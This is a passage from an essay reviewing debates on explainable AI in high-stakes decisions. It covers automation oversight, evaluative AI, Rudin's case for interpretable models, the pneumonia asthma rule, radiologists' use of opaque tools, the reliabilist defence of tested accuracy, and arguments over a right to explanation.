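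Being out of the loop may also harm her less than it harms a plant operator, who sometimes has to respond within seconds. She can often inspect the finished program and go back to an earlier version if it is wrong. But she can't undo a mistake this way if the agent has already sent a payment or published a customer's records.

### Explanation without a recommendation

Bainbridge wrote that if an operator must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer should decide by methods and at a speed that he can follow, even if other methods would be more efficient. Otherwise he cannot trace its reasoning to find where he disagrees. So she did not regard understanding as a distraction from involvement. Endsley similarly lists poor understanding of automation as a problem alongside the out-of-the-loop problem. One of her cases is an airliner that crashed on its way to Cali, Colombia.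 The crew selected "R", expecting the navigation computer to take them to a nearby beacon called Rozo, but in its database "R" meant Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá. The aircraft turned away from Cali, and the crew took more than a minute to notice and several more to work out what had happened. A clear account of where the aircraft was heading, and why, could have saved them time.

Explanations can also give the user something to do. A physician who suspects a mistyped lactate value could remove it and see how the risk score changes. An explanation also doesn't have to come with a recommendation. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-Driven Decision Support* (Miller, 2023) discusses designs that first show the explanatory information and withhold the recommendation, so that the user has to think about the case. Miller considers these designs an improvement, but objects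 that they still explain only the machine's preferred answer.

Miller proposes "evaluative AI", which normally makes no recommendation. The user chooses a hypothesis, and the system gives her evidence for and against it. In his example, a tool for diagnosing skin lesions highlights the three most likely of seven possible diagnoses. If the physician selects basal cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer, the tool shows that the lesion's colour, scarring, occasional bleeding and location on the back support this diagnosis, and that its asymmetric shape, itching and recent change of colour count against it. She can examine the other diagnoses in the same way before she decides.

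With a conventional explanation, the physician has to work out both what is causing the patient's symptoms and why the system gave its answer. Evaluative AI's explanations focus on the symptoms. Miller bases the design on research by the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues, who found that people use intuition to narrow the options to a few and then look for evidence about each. Good decision makers also look for evidence against the option they favour. Miller thinks a single recommendation makes people fixate on one option and neglect the rest.

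Miller introduces the idea with two imaginary friends. Bluster always tells you what to do and why, while Prudence only comments on your own proposals. When he polled the audience at a talk, three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. This is poor evidence that Prudence would be more useful, because Miller cites experiments in which the designs that were better at reducing overreliance were the least popular.

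Miller also admits that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that his approach will probably demand more mental effort. Both the shortlist and the evidence come from a fallible model. If the tool leaves the correct diagnosis off the shortlist, the physician may never consider it. If it wrongly treats itching as evidence against carcinoma, she has to catch the error. Evaluative AI still leaves her uncertain about the system's output, though she may find a single claim about itching easier to judge than a complete diagnosis.

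### Control as the goal

Hattab (2026) argues in *Human Agency, Causality, and the Human Computer Interface in High-Stakes Artificial Intelligence* that the main challenge is to preserve human causal control, and regards the usual emphasis on trustworthy AI as a dangerous distraction. To be in control, the user must be able to form an intention, act on it and see the result. An AI system can get in the way of this because its user may not know what it is doing, why, or what will happen if she intervenes. Her uncertainty about the effect of intervening goes beyond the doubt about correctness that Zhang and Hußmann describe.

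Hattab criticises SHAP and LIME for reporting only correlations. A high score for fever in a diagnostic model, for example, doesn't show whether the fever caused the condition or something else caused both. He proposes a system that combines a causal model with estimates of uncertainty and an interface that lets the user override a decision, tell the system to ignore a feature or rerun the analysis with her own hypothesis. He doesn't test this design, and acknowledges that current causal methods are inadequate and that ordinary training data usually lack the information those methods need.

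His argument combines several kinds of causal knowledge. What would cure the patient depends on the patient's body, what would change the risk score depends on the model, and whether the physician can overrule the system depends on the physician's authority and the interface. The physician may be completely free to reject a warning without knowing what would cure the patient or what would change the score.

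One of Hattab's main examples is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The operators saw the message "Malfunction 54", which they could not interpret. They were used to minor faults, so they carried on and gave further doses. Hattab uses the case to argue against designing for trust, but it also supports explanation, because the operators could have stopped the treatment and needed a message that told them why they should.

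### When the AI is better than the user

Hattab would judge a system by how well and how safely the user and the AI perform together. He cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone as showing that combinations of people and AI frequently fail to outperform AI alone, and treats this as a sign that their collaboration is breaking down. But users may do worse than the AI because they overrule it when it is right. In that case, giving users more control could make the results worse, and by Hattab's own measure designers should give them less.

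Suppose an AI system answers a yes-or-no question about 100 patients and gets five wrong. A physician working alone gets 15 wrong, and they never err on the same patient, so they disagree about 20 patients. If she cannot tell who is right and follows her own judgement in half of these cases, she can expect ten errors, twice as many as the AI alone. To beat the AI, she must settle at least 16 of the 20 disagreements correctly. Reasoning forward gives her her own opinion, but she also needs to know when to abandon it. Bainbridge's problem of the missing standard therefore affects active users as well as passive ones.

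Zhang and Hußmann do not rule out automatic systems, and they leave open when users need a more active part. Miller recommends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where the person is accountable and has time to explore the options. He accepts that recommendations may be better for decisions at scale. But Zhang and colleagues most expect supervision to fail in long streams of cases. A hiring manager with 500 applications is likely to supervise badly, but she also doesn't have time to work through them all with an evaluative tool. Her employer could hire more people to assess them, or limit the damage from errors by letting the system choose only whom to interview first and keeping every applicant under consideration.

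## The view that opacity is the core problem, and the reply that tested reliability is enough

Nobody understands a large neural network the way engineers understand a car's brakes, so some researchers think developers should keep such models out of high-stakes decisions wherever they can. Others reply that medicine has long used treatments nobody could explain, and that thorough testing is enough.

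### Models that people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin urges developers to build models that people can read instead of explaining models that people can't. She calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to follow or if its owner keeps it secret. A readable model has a restricted form, such as a handful of rules.

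Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in American bail and parole decisions to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors. Rudin compares it with a model that a program called CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida. The whole model is:

- If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
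- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On the Broward County data, the two models had similar rates of false alarms and misses. CORELS finds such lists by making the following sum as small as possible:

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

With λ at 0.01, an extra rule is included only if it corrects at least one case in 100. Rudin admits that such searches can be very hard, though CORELS took less than a minute here.

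At least for data made up of meaningful measurements such as age or blood pressure, Rudin rejects many researchers' assumption that a readable model must be less accurate. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. The larger gains came from reading the results, finding mistakes in the data and correcting them. She had not yet found a high-stakes problem that needed a black box, though she accepts that there may be one. Her case is weaker for images, where deep learning has a large advantage and it is harder to say what a readable model would be.

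She suggests a law against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. A milder version would only require companies to report how well readable models do on the same task.

Like the email sorter, a readable model can still leave its user unsure. A judge can follow the first CORELS rule exactly without knowing whether the 19-year-old man in front of her will be arrested.

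### Rudin's objections to explanations added afterwards

Rudin argues, as Afroogh and colleagues later did, that an explanation of a black box can't be fully faithful to it. If the explanation is wrong a tenth of the time, she says, nobody can trust it or the model it describes. This goes too far, because a physician can benefit from a sepsis warning that is right one time in four, and could also use a fallible explanation as a clue. Rudin's objection is stronger when a hospital relies on explanations to certify a model, because the model's fault may lie in the tenth of cases that the explanations get wrong.

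An explanation can also predict a model's outputs well and still be wrong about how the model reaches them. Suppose a model predicts arrests from age and criminal record, which both correlate with race. A second model built to imitate the first might do so fairly well by using race, which would wrongly suggest that the first predicts an arrest because the person is black. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it accused COMPAS of depending on race. She would call such results "summaries of predictions".

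Other explanations are accurate but leave out too much. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affected the output. Rudin shows two nearly identical maps for the same photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The maps show a user which part of the picture mattered but not why it suggested a dog.

Two further objections concern the people who use the system. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is, so judges have to account for that themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this, which they could see at once in a readable model. Complicated models also need a lot of data entry. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error, and the effect on the score will be hard to notice.

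### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a group of American researchers tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks made the best predictions. On one dataset, when comparing a patient who died with one who survived, the network rated the first as higher risk 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression. But the researchers decided not to use the networks on patients, for reasons described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015).

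A less accurate method that produced readable rules had learned from the same data that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. Physicians consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but the doctors on the project concluded that the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually admitted patients with asthma at once, often to intensive care. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that people with asthma probably pay more attention to their breathing and seek help sooner. They received such good care that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to choose outpatients could have sent home the kind of patients who had survived because hospitals admitted them.

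The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining the networks without asthma patients. They worried more about patterns they hadn't found. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also receive aggressive treatment and so appear to be at low risk. So they chose logistic regression instead. It too had learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct this by changing one number.

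Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, with a more flexible kind of readable model. It gives each measurement a score, adds scores for a few pairs of measurements, and converts the total into a probability:

log-odds of death = baseline + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ).

Each *f* is a curve or map that a person can inspect. If the baseline corresponds to a 10% risk of death and asthma contributes −0.5, the predicted risk falls to about 6%. A developer who disagrees can set the contribution to zero or make it positive. The new model also learned the asthma pattern. It gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain too, which nobody had noticed in the 1990s and which Caruana and colleagues suspect has a similar cause.

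The readable model was also slightly more accurate than the black boxes in the comparison. It ranked pairs of patients correctly 85.7% of the time, against 84.6% for random forests and 84.9% for LogitBoost. This supports Rudin's claim about accuracy, but the researchers in the 1990s had no such model and had to give up some accuracy for one they could read.

### Why testing did not reveal the error

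Developers normally test a model on patients they left out of its training, and the later study had 4,352 of them. They came from the same dataset as the training patients, so those with asthma had also received prompt and intensive care, and a model that gave them a low risk was predicting correctly. Caruana (2022) notes in his slides that learning such patterns gives a model high test accuracy. Correcting the asthma score would probably make the model look slightly worse on the test. Rudin's proposed law would therefore have to compare models by how well they serve their intended use, which the usual accuracy figure may not measure.

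A confidence figure would not have helped either. Suppose the model gave 100 asthma patients a 5% risk of death, all of them received intensive care, and five died. The model would be perfectly calibrated for patients who received intensive care, but the figure could be badly wrong for patients the hospital sent home because of it.

This is a problem for Zhang and Hußmann's view that the difficulty lies in the user's uncertainty. A physician using this model would have seen a low risk figure from a system with excellent test results, and she might have felt too little uncertainty rather than too much. Some of their remedies would still protect her patients. If a nurse telephoned everyone the next day, for instance, a mistaken decision to send someone home would be less dangerous. But the hospital would need some reason to expect such mistakes before it paid for the calls.

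Caruana points out that an insurer could use the same model safely. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the care they normally receive, and under that care patients with asthma really do have a lower risk. The model becomes dangerous when a hospital uses it to change the care.

The pneumonia case is weaker evidence against black boxes than it first appears. The researchers never observed the asthma pattern in the neural networks, though the networks probably learned it. They could have checked without reading the network by entering the same patient with and without asthma and comparing the two risks. They could have repeated this for each of the 46 measurements, although testing combinations is laborious because 46 measurements form 1,035 pairs. This is a kind of explanation added afterwards, and it might well have exposed the fault. Rudin makes a similar concession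 about a network for reading X-rays that picked up on the word "portable", which appeared on images from one type of machine. She says that even an "explainable" model would have revealed this. The pneumonia case therefore shows that someone should find out what a model relies on, but it doesn't settle whether that person has to be able to read the whole model.

### Three opaque tools in one hospital

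The pneumonia researchers stopped an opaque model before it reached any patients, whereas Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied professionals who already had opaque tools at work. Over ten months in a large American teaching hospital, they watched radiologists make more than 1,000 diagnoses and conducted 33 interviews. The 40 radiologists worked in three departments. One department used AI to look for lung cancer, another to look for breast cancer, and the third to estimate the age of children's bones from hand X-rays. All three tools used neural networks and had good published results, but none provided explanations. The radiologists formed their own opinion before looking at the tool's result.

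In all three departments, the tool disagreed with the radiologist in most of the cases the researchers observed. The radiologists couldn't question the tool or tell why it disagreed, so these cases made them especially uncertain. A breast radiologist wondered why the tool had marked some calcium deposits and ignored others that looked identical to her. Radiologists who estimated bone age didn't know which bones the tool gave most weight, and one began to wonder whether she could read bone ages at all. This is good evidence that opacity adds to output uncertainty, which Zhang and Hußmann had only asserted.

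Only the lung radiologists regularly used the tool's results in their final diagnoses. When it marked a spot they had passed over, they enlarged that part of the scan, moved through the neighbouring slices, changed the contrast and compared older scans. One of them examined three spots that the tool had marked and he hadn't, then rejected one and added the other two to his report. The lung radiologists were more certain after consulting the tool than before, including when they overruled it. Lebovitz and colleagues call this work "AI interrogation". The name is slightly misleading, because the radiologists were examining the scan and learned nothing about the tool's reasons.

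The breast radiologists usually glanced at the marked area and dismissed it. They saw more than 100 patients a day each and had less than three minutes per patient. They also had less to look at, since a mammogram offers a few views of each breast while a CT scan consists of many thin slices. Judging malignancy was the harder part for them. The lung radiologists had more trouble spotting nodules, so a tool that marked a location gave them the help they wanted.

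The lung department's experience supports the view that users can manage without transparency if they have the time and the means to check an output in some other way. The breast department's experience suggests that they may ignore a tool when they don't. But the three departments differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of any one difference, and since none of the tools explained its results, we can't tell whether explanations would have persuaded the breast department to use its tool. We also don't know which department used AI best, because Lebovitz and colleagues lacked long-term results for the patients. They say it is unclear whether ignoring the breast tool led to better or worse treatment.

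### The argument for tested reliability

Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain. In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London based an argument about AI on such gaps in medical knowledge. Buijsman (2026), who disagrees with him, sets out the argument in *Accuracy is not all you need!* Medicine has often lacked a theory of why its treatments work, and physicians are imperfect at explaining their own decisions, so it would be unreasonable to demand more from AI. Demanding more could also harm patients. If a hospital chooses a readable model over a more accurate opaque one, some patients will go undiagnosed and others will have unnecessary tests. Physicians have a duty to prevent such harm, so London thinks they should put accuracy first where medicine doesn't understand the underlying causes.

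In 2021, Durán and Jongsma supported the argument with reliabilism, a theory of knowledge. According to reliabilism, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't say how the process works. Most people trust their eyesight in this way. Durán and Jongsma apply the theory to algorithms and call this "computational reliabilism". In their example, a physician is justified in trusting a chemotherapy dose recommended by an AI system if the system is reliable. They don't try to open the black box, because they think she doesn't need to see inside it.

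Durán and Jongsma ask for more than a good test score. As Buijsman explains, the evidence for reliability also includes formal methods, the competence of experts, the standards of the research field, and how people use and maintain the system. A program that judged criminality from photographs of faces might do well on a test, but it would still fail this standard, because experts know that the shape of a face is no guide to crime. This sensible requirement would also rule out using asthma as a sign of safety. But experts can object only if someone knows that the model relies on the face or the asthma. The stricter standard therefore seems to require some transparency for the people who do the checking.

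Rozario and Čevora (2023), in *Explainable AI does not provide the explanations end-users are asking for*, accept something like this. They recommend validation instead of explanation for end users, but want developers to disclose code and training data so that outsiders can validate the system. They take clinical trials as their example, in which researchers test a drug in stages and keep monitoring it after release. They also report that clients in their own projects sometimes preferred the simplified explanation to the model, because it was easier to follow and agreed with what they already believed, although it was much less accurate. They work for a commercial company and give no figures, so this is an anecdote, but it illustrates how an explanation could make decisions worse.

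The comparison with drugs is less favourable to AI than it seems. Drug trials measure what happens to people who take the drug, while most accuracy tests only compare a model's predictions with old records. The pneumonia networks had passed an accuracy test of this kind and were candidates for a clinical trial. A trial might have exposed the asthma pattern, but only after the hospital had sent some patients with asthma home.

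### From many patients to one

A trial can also miss an error that affects only a few people. Suppose a model makes the right recommendation for 9,500 of 10,000 patients, but for only 380 of the 500 who have asthma. Its accuracy is 95% overall but 76% for patients with asthma. A physician who relies on the overall figure when treating a patient with asthma will trust the model far too much.

A defender of reliability can reply that she should use the second figure. This is fair, and testers often report results for separate groups. But her patient may also be 88 years old, have a history of chest pain and have arrived from a nursing home. Each detail she adds makes the group more like him but leaves fewer test patients in it, until there are none. She has to decide which details matter, and she can't do that from the average alone.

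Knowing the grounds for an output can help with this. Suppose a sepsis warning rests mainly on a high lactate level, and the physician knows that her patient has just had a seizure, which also raises lactate. She has good reason to discount the warning, even if nobody has tested the model on patients who have just had seizures. She is still relying on averages over other patients, since that is how medicine learned that seizures raise lactate, but the explanation lets her use a more relevant average.

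Reliability can also change from place to place, as it did with the sepsis model. Rudin notes that accuracy may drop substantially when a hospital buys new X-ray equipment. Defenders of reliability can propose monitoring, which Durán and Jongsma's standard seems to require. Monitoring works well for frequent errors that soon come to light, but badly for rare ones, because patients have to suffer several of them before anyone sees a pattern.

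Both sides agree that patients should get the right treatment, but they disagree about what a physician should do when her patient may differ from those in the tests. Durán and Jongsma would have her rely on the process unless she has evidence against it. Rudin would say the model's opacity prevents her from getting that evidence. The lung radiologists got it from the scan, so in their case Rudin would be wrong. A physician who has to judge today whether a patient will survive at home has nothing comparable to look at.

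### Transparency for developers and for physicians

The developers found the asthma rule and asked the project's doctors about it before any physician used the model with patients. If they repair the model, physicians who use it later don't need an explanation of the fault. The case therefore mainly supports transparency for developers, a conclusion Zhang and Hußmann could accept.

Developers will miss some errors, however. A physician who saw "asthma: lowers risk" beside a patient's name would probably object, which could protect the patient. How often this would happen depends on what she has time to read. Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model has 56 components, most of which a developer could study in an afternoon. Their model for predicting whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days has more than 4,000, and they show the six that raise a given patient's risk the most. Unlike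 many explanations of a black box, this list is faithful to the model, but it would omit a dangerous component that lowers the predicted risk, as asthma did.

Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2026), in *Critical Engagement*, offer a better argument for transparency in patient care. They concede that a hospital can test whether an opaque model is accurate and fair, but argue that a physician who can see the reasons for a model's recommendation may learn from them. In their example, a doctor intends to give one treatment and the model recommends another, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. She investigates and learns that people of that ethnicity are more likely to carry a genetic disposition she had overlooked, so she changes her mind. Following an opaque model's recommendation would have helped this patient just as much, but she now also knows something she can use with future patients,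 and she could have rejected the advice if the reason had been bad. Lim and colleagues regard this as a benefit to weigh against others, such as greater accuracy, and they limit the claim to explanations that describe the model closely.

The asthma rule shows a danger in their proposal. The doctors recognised it as misleading because they already knew that asthma is dangerous in pneumonia. If the model had produced a similar rule about an obscure blood protein, they might have taken it for a discovery. Lim and colleagues mention a study of cardiac arrest in which an AI's predictions drew attention to creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove, and researchers later included it in a new score for choosing patients for a treatment. They rightly say that someone still has to find out why creatinine matters. A physician on a busy ward can't do that research. She is best at catching mistakes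 about familiar things, so she is most likely to learn something false about subjects she doesn't know well.

### Accurate systems and worse decisions

Buijsman's main reply to London is that an accurate system doesn't guarantee accurate decisions, because in high-stakes work a person usually decides how to act on the system's output. He cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with the help of AI. Recruiters whose system was right 85% of the time did worse than those whose system was right 75% of the time, apparently because they made less effort. In another experiment, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. They were right 55.5% of the time without AI and 53.9% of the time with a system that was right 86% of the time. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer 72% of the time.

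These results show that a hospital needs to know more than a model's accuracy, but they don't refute London's deeper point that patient outcomes should decide the matter. He could reply that the hospital should test the physician and the model together. Buijsman agrees that if an opaque system still produces better outcomes despite these difficulties, there is no outcome-based objection to it. He expects good explanations to make errors easier to catch, but admits that the methods tested so far have mostly made little difference.

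Buijsman would keep opaque systems away from the decisions people have to explain. He describes a health insurer whose system automatically pays the claims it scores highly. Employees examine the rest without seeing any AI advice, so a person can give reasons for every refusal. The insurer checks samples of the automatic payments. Buijsman therefore accepts tested reliability for the payments, where an error costs the insurer money but deprives no patient of treatment. The expert certification that Afroogh and colleagues propose would suit a tool like the sepsis model, whose output can't be limited to good news, but the experts would face the same difficulty with patients unlike those in their tests.

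### Whether opacity matters apart from the errors it hides

Most arguments against opacity are about errors. The asthma rule, the word "portable" and the mistyped COMPAS forms would be harmless if the outputs were correct. Rudin also complains that companies profit from secret models without suffering the consequences of wrong predictions, but this would matter much less if wrong predictions were very rare.

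Her separate point about the judge is that even if COMPAS estimates the risk well from the facts it has, the judge still needs to know whether those facts include the seriousness of the crime. A judge who doesn't know may count it twice or leave it out. A physician has the same problem when she knows something that isn't in the chart. Both could manage with a list of the inputs, a modest kind of transparency, but the list wouldn't show them how much weight to give the extra fact.

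If a sepsis model were always right, the physician would have nothing to add to its warnings and no errors to catch. A loan officer with an equally perfect model could still object to its grounds, and a patient might still have a claim to be given reasons. But for the physician's own decisions, the only loss would be the one Lim and colleagues describe, since she would treat every patient correctly without learning why. She might notice this when the system broke down. When the AI broke down for one of the lung radiologists at the American hospital, she messaged a technician, then telephoned, and finally, reluctantly, wrote her report without it.

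## The view that explanation has value of its own

A patient who received the right treatment may still feel wronged if nobody can tell her why she received it. Testing the system more thoroughly doesn't address her complaint, because she isn't complaining about an error. Several philosophers think that people in her position are owed reasons, but most of them argue for this by appealing to something else that reasons protect.

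In 2018, Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas distinguished three reasons people give for explaining a model. The first is that explanation is an inherent good because it respects a person's autonomy, dignity and personhood. The second is that explanation enables action. An applicant who learns that a bank refused her because of her debts can pay some of them off and apply again. The third is that explanation reveals the basis of a decision, so that people can argue about whether that basis is justified.

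An explanation can help people act without justifying the rule it explains. Suppose a bank refuses loans to people who shop at discount stores. Applicants given a truthful explanation would learn to shop elsewhere, but the rule would be no better. Selbst and Barocas complain that such explanations leave the rules unquestioned and shift responsibility for bad outcomes from the system's designers to the people it affects. They think explanation clearly has inherent value too, but set this aside because it is hard to quantify or compare with accuracy and fairness. It also gives designers little guidance about what kind of explanation to provide.

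### The patient who did not get the kidney

One way to test whether explanation has value of its own is to imagine a case in which it has no use. Suppose an AI system correctly allocates a donated kidney to one of two patients. The other patient is dying, can't appeal, and won't live long enough to be considered for another kidney. The hospital has already checked the system, so explaining its choice to him wouldn't help anyone else either. If he still has a claim to know why the kidney went to someone else, explanation has value apart from its uses.

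Many people would probably say that he has a claim to an explanation. They may be thinking of the comfort it would bring him, but then the explanation would still be a means to something else. If only comfort mattered, though, the hospital could invent a soothing story, and this would seem to wrong him further. So he has a claim to the truth, or to treatment that includes telling him the truth.

This is an intuition about an unusual case, and it won't persuade anyone who doesn't share it. It may also come from habit, since explanations are useful so often that people may keep wanting them even when they have no use.

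### Colaner's three arguments

Colaner (2022), in *Is explainable artificial intelligence intrinsically valuable?*, defends the inherent value of explanation, which Selbst and Barocas set aside. He accepts that explanations promote fairness, trust and accountability, but argues that they are also valuable in themselves because unexplainable systems can be dehumanising. He gives three arguments, from participation, knowledge and actualisation, and considers each sufficient on its own.

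A critic could reply that if unexplained decisions are bad because they dehumanise people, the real value lies in treating people as human, and explanation is only a means to that. But explanation may be part of treating them that way. When the hospital tells the dying patient why the kidney went to someone else, telling him is itself a way of respecting him, as apologising is a way of taking responsibility. On this reading, explanation isn't quite an end in itself, but nothing else can replace it.

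The argument from participation seems the least likely to show that explanation has value of its own. People want to take part in decisions because they want to influence them. A tenant who receives a full explanation of why she must leave but has no chance to respond has not taken part in the decision.

Knowledge is a better candidate. People often want to know the truth about their own lives even when they can do nothing with it, as adopted children want to know who their birth parents were. But this desire extends to much more than how AI systems work. The dying patient might care more about whether the other patient recovered than about how the system ranked the two of them.

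If actualisation means realising one's capacities, explanation would contribute to it by helping people understand and direct their lives. Explanation would then be valuable as a small part of actualisation if understanding is one of those capacities, and as a means to it if not.

Colaner sensibly says only that unexplainable systems *can* be dehumanising, because an unexplainable spam filter doesn't degrade anyone. The value he describes seems to depend on how much the decision matters to the person and whether someone else has power over her.

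In *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?*, Brand and Nannini (2023) prefer to describe explainability as a moral duty because they think this gives a more complete moral picture than describing it in terms of rights. This doesn't settle whether explanation is an end in itself, because people can have a duty to provide something that is valuable only as a means. For example, a landlord has a duty to fit smoke alarms, which are valuable only because they save lives.

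### A right to explanation

The best-developed case for a right to explanation does not rely on explanation being good in itself. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) begins with Josef K., the hero of Franz Kafka's *The Trial*. The police arrest him without telling him the charge, and he goes through the whole criminal process and is executed without learning what he did or what the rules are. He could not have avoided punishment by obeying the law, or shown that he was innocent.

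Her real-world example is a model called IMPACT, which Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to identify ineffective teachers. The city used its results in deciding whom to dismiss. The model was complex and proprietary, and the dismissed teachers couldn't find anyone to explain the decision to them.

Vredenburgh thinks that Josef K. and the teachers lacked "informed self-advocacy", a group of three abilities. People need to be able to put their interests to those who make the rules (representation), to plan their lives around the rules (agency), and to get mistakes and unfair decisions corrected (accountability). She argues that a right must meet three conditions:

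- It protects an important and widespread interest that is under threat.
- It protects that interest better than the alternatives would.
- Its costs are tolerable, meaning that nobody could reasonably reject it.

The interest in self-advocacy matters most in hierarchical institutions that people can't avoid. Courts are an example, and so are banks if people need credit to live a normal life.

Most of the dispute is about the second condition, because evidence might serve as well as explanation. Vredenburgh discusses Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013 and was rejected for all of them. The applications included personality tests, and a friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest score. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, was able to file a discrimination complaint without an explanation. But Vredenburgh points out that most applicants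 don't have a father who is a lawyer. Someone who learns that an employer rejected her because of her credit score may not know that the employer used it to measure trustworthiness, or that it is probably a poor measure. To object, she needs to know why the employer thought it relevant.

She therefore asks for an account of the rules and the main reasons for them, which people need for representation and accountability. She also asks for information about what generally causes the outcomes that the rules reward, such as repaying a loan, so that people can plan.

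A simple explanation may leave out what matters, a complete one may be too hard to understand, and an institution can't afford to write one for each person. Vredenburgh argues that institutions should describe their rules at a high level, with free experts to help people use the descriptions. An Australian system for detecting welfare fraud shows how little detail may be necessary. It estimated what people earned each fortnight by spreading their yearly income evenly over the year. Suppose a woman earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earned nothing and claimed benefits for the other half. The system would assume that she had earned $1,000 a fortnight while claiming. She can see the mistake once she knows the rule, without needing the computer code or an official's private motives.

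Vredenburgh calls explanation a "necessary means", so it is valuable because it lets people influence decisions, plan around them and contest them. A right to explanation would not help the dying patient, who can no longer do any of these things. The right applies to human bureaucracies as much as to AI.

### The argument from autonomy

Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, imagines a system called GOV-1 that fills all government jobs based on applicants' answers to a questionnaire. It chooses better candidates than any person or other system could. It is fair, applicants can ask for another assessment, and the government takes responsibility for mistakes. But nobody knows how it weighs the answers. A student who wants to work for the government can't tell whether to aim for high grades or spend a year abroad, or whether she was wrong to give up her role in the student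 union to take an extra mathematics course.

Vaassen argues that GOV-1 undermines the student's autonomy, meaning her ability to shape her life according to her own goals. He treats an explanation as knowledge of what causes an outcome and how the outcome would change if the causes changed. On this definition, a student without an explanation doesn't know how to affect the result, so better accuracy can't solve the problem.

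GOV-1 is a strong example against the view that explanation matters only because systems make mistakes. But the student needs a guide to the criteria before she chooses her courses. An explanation of her rejection would come years too late, except as guidance for her next application. She also needs options that suit her circumstances. Vaassen notes that one person who wants a mortgage may find it easier to get a better-paid job than to move to another district, while another may find the reverse, so a single suggested change may be useless to a given applicant.

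He also describes the drawbacks. If everyone learns that GOV-1 favours members of debating clubs, students with no interest in debating will join, and membership will become a weaker sign of their abilities. If it favours graduates of expensive universities, publishing this may mainly help families who can pay. And a government that insists on reasons ordinary people can follow may have to give up good reasons that only experts understand.

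Vaassen says his argument shows only that transparency is valuable as a means of supporting autonomy. He leaves open whether transparency or autonomy is valuable in itself. One could go further and say that knowing how important decisions are made is part of being autonomous. Even then, the argument gives people little reason to want explanations that mention only things they can't change, such as their age.

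Kim and Routledge, in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, base a right to explanation on trust between companies and the people whose data they use. They deny that informed consent is a one-time transaction, since companies often use data later for other purposes. On their view too, explanation is valuable for the sake of something else.

### The case against a right

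In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that in most cases no such right exists. They consider a right to an explanation of a particular bureaucratic decision, a right based on the idea that governments owe citizens a public justification, and a right to a general account of a whole automated system. In their view, each is superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to secure the good it is meant to secure. They admit that sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but think such cases are too rare and scattered to support anything as weighty as a right.

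Suppose a welfare office refuses 10,000 claims in a year, and 200 of the refusals are wrong. An audit finds a pattern behind 150 of the wrongful refusals. Another 40 claimants win their appeals by resubmitting their documents, which leaves only ten people whom an explanation could help.

Vredenburgh would probably reply that nobody knows in advance who the ten are, so the office can protect them only by allowing everyone to ask for an explanation. If 1,000 people ask and each answer takes an official 15 minutes, the office will spend 250 hours to help ten people. That is a reasonable amount of time if they would otherwise lose their homes, but a lot if they would only lose a parking permit. She could add that some of the 40 might not have appealed without an explanation, since people rarely contest a decision when they can't see what is wrong with it.

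Buijsman gives another reason the alternatives may not be enough. An institution can publish a system's goals, error rates and biases, which lets people object to the system as a whole. But a system can be acceptable overall and still make a bad inference about one person. That person may agree with all the facts in her file and dispute only what the institution inferred from them, and she can't dispute the inference without knowing what it was.

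The reply is weaker if the institution uses a model that nobody can interpret. Vredenburgh suggests building a simpler model that imitates it and explaining the simpler one. But as Rudin objected, the simpler model may reproduce the outputs without using the same reasoning. A claimant could then spend her appeal contesting reasons that played no part in the decision. A defender of the right could insist on an interpretable model, but if it is less accurate, more people will receive wrong decisions in the first place.

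Karlan and Kugelberg also object that supporters of the right demand more justification for automated decisions than for similar decisions in science policy. This objection doesn't apply to Vredenburgh, who defends a right that covers any opaque institution people can't avoid.

Robbins raises a different objection, that an explanation is useful only to someone who already knows which considerations are acceptable for the decision. Such a person, he says, could write the rules into an ordinary program and would not need machine learning. Robbins overlooks how much easier it is to recognise a bad reason than to list all the good ones. A judge knows that a defendant's religion should not count against him, although she couldn't write a formula for predicting who will reoffend.

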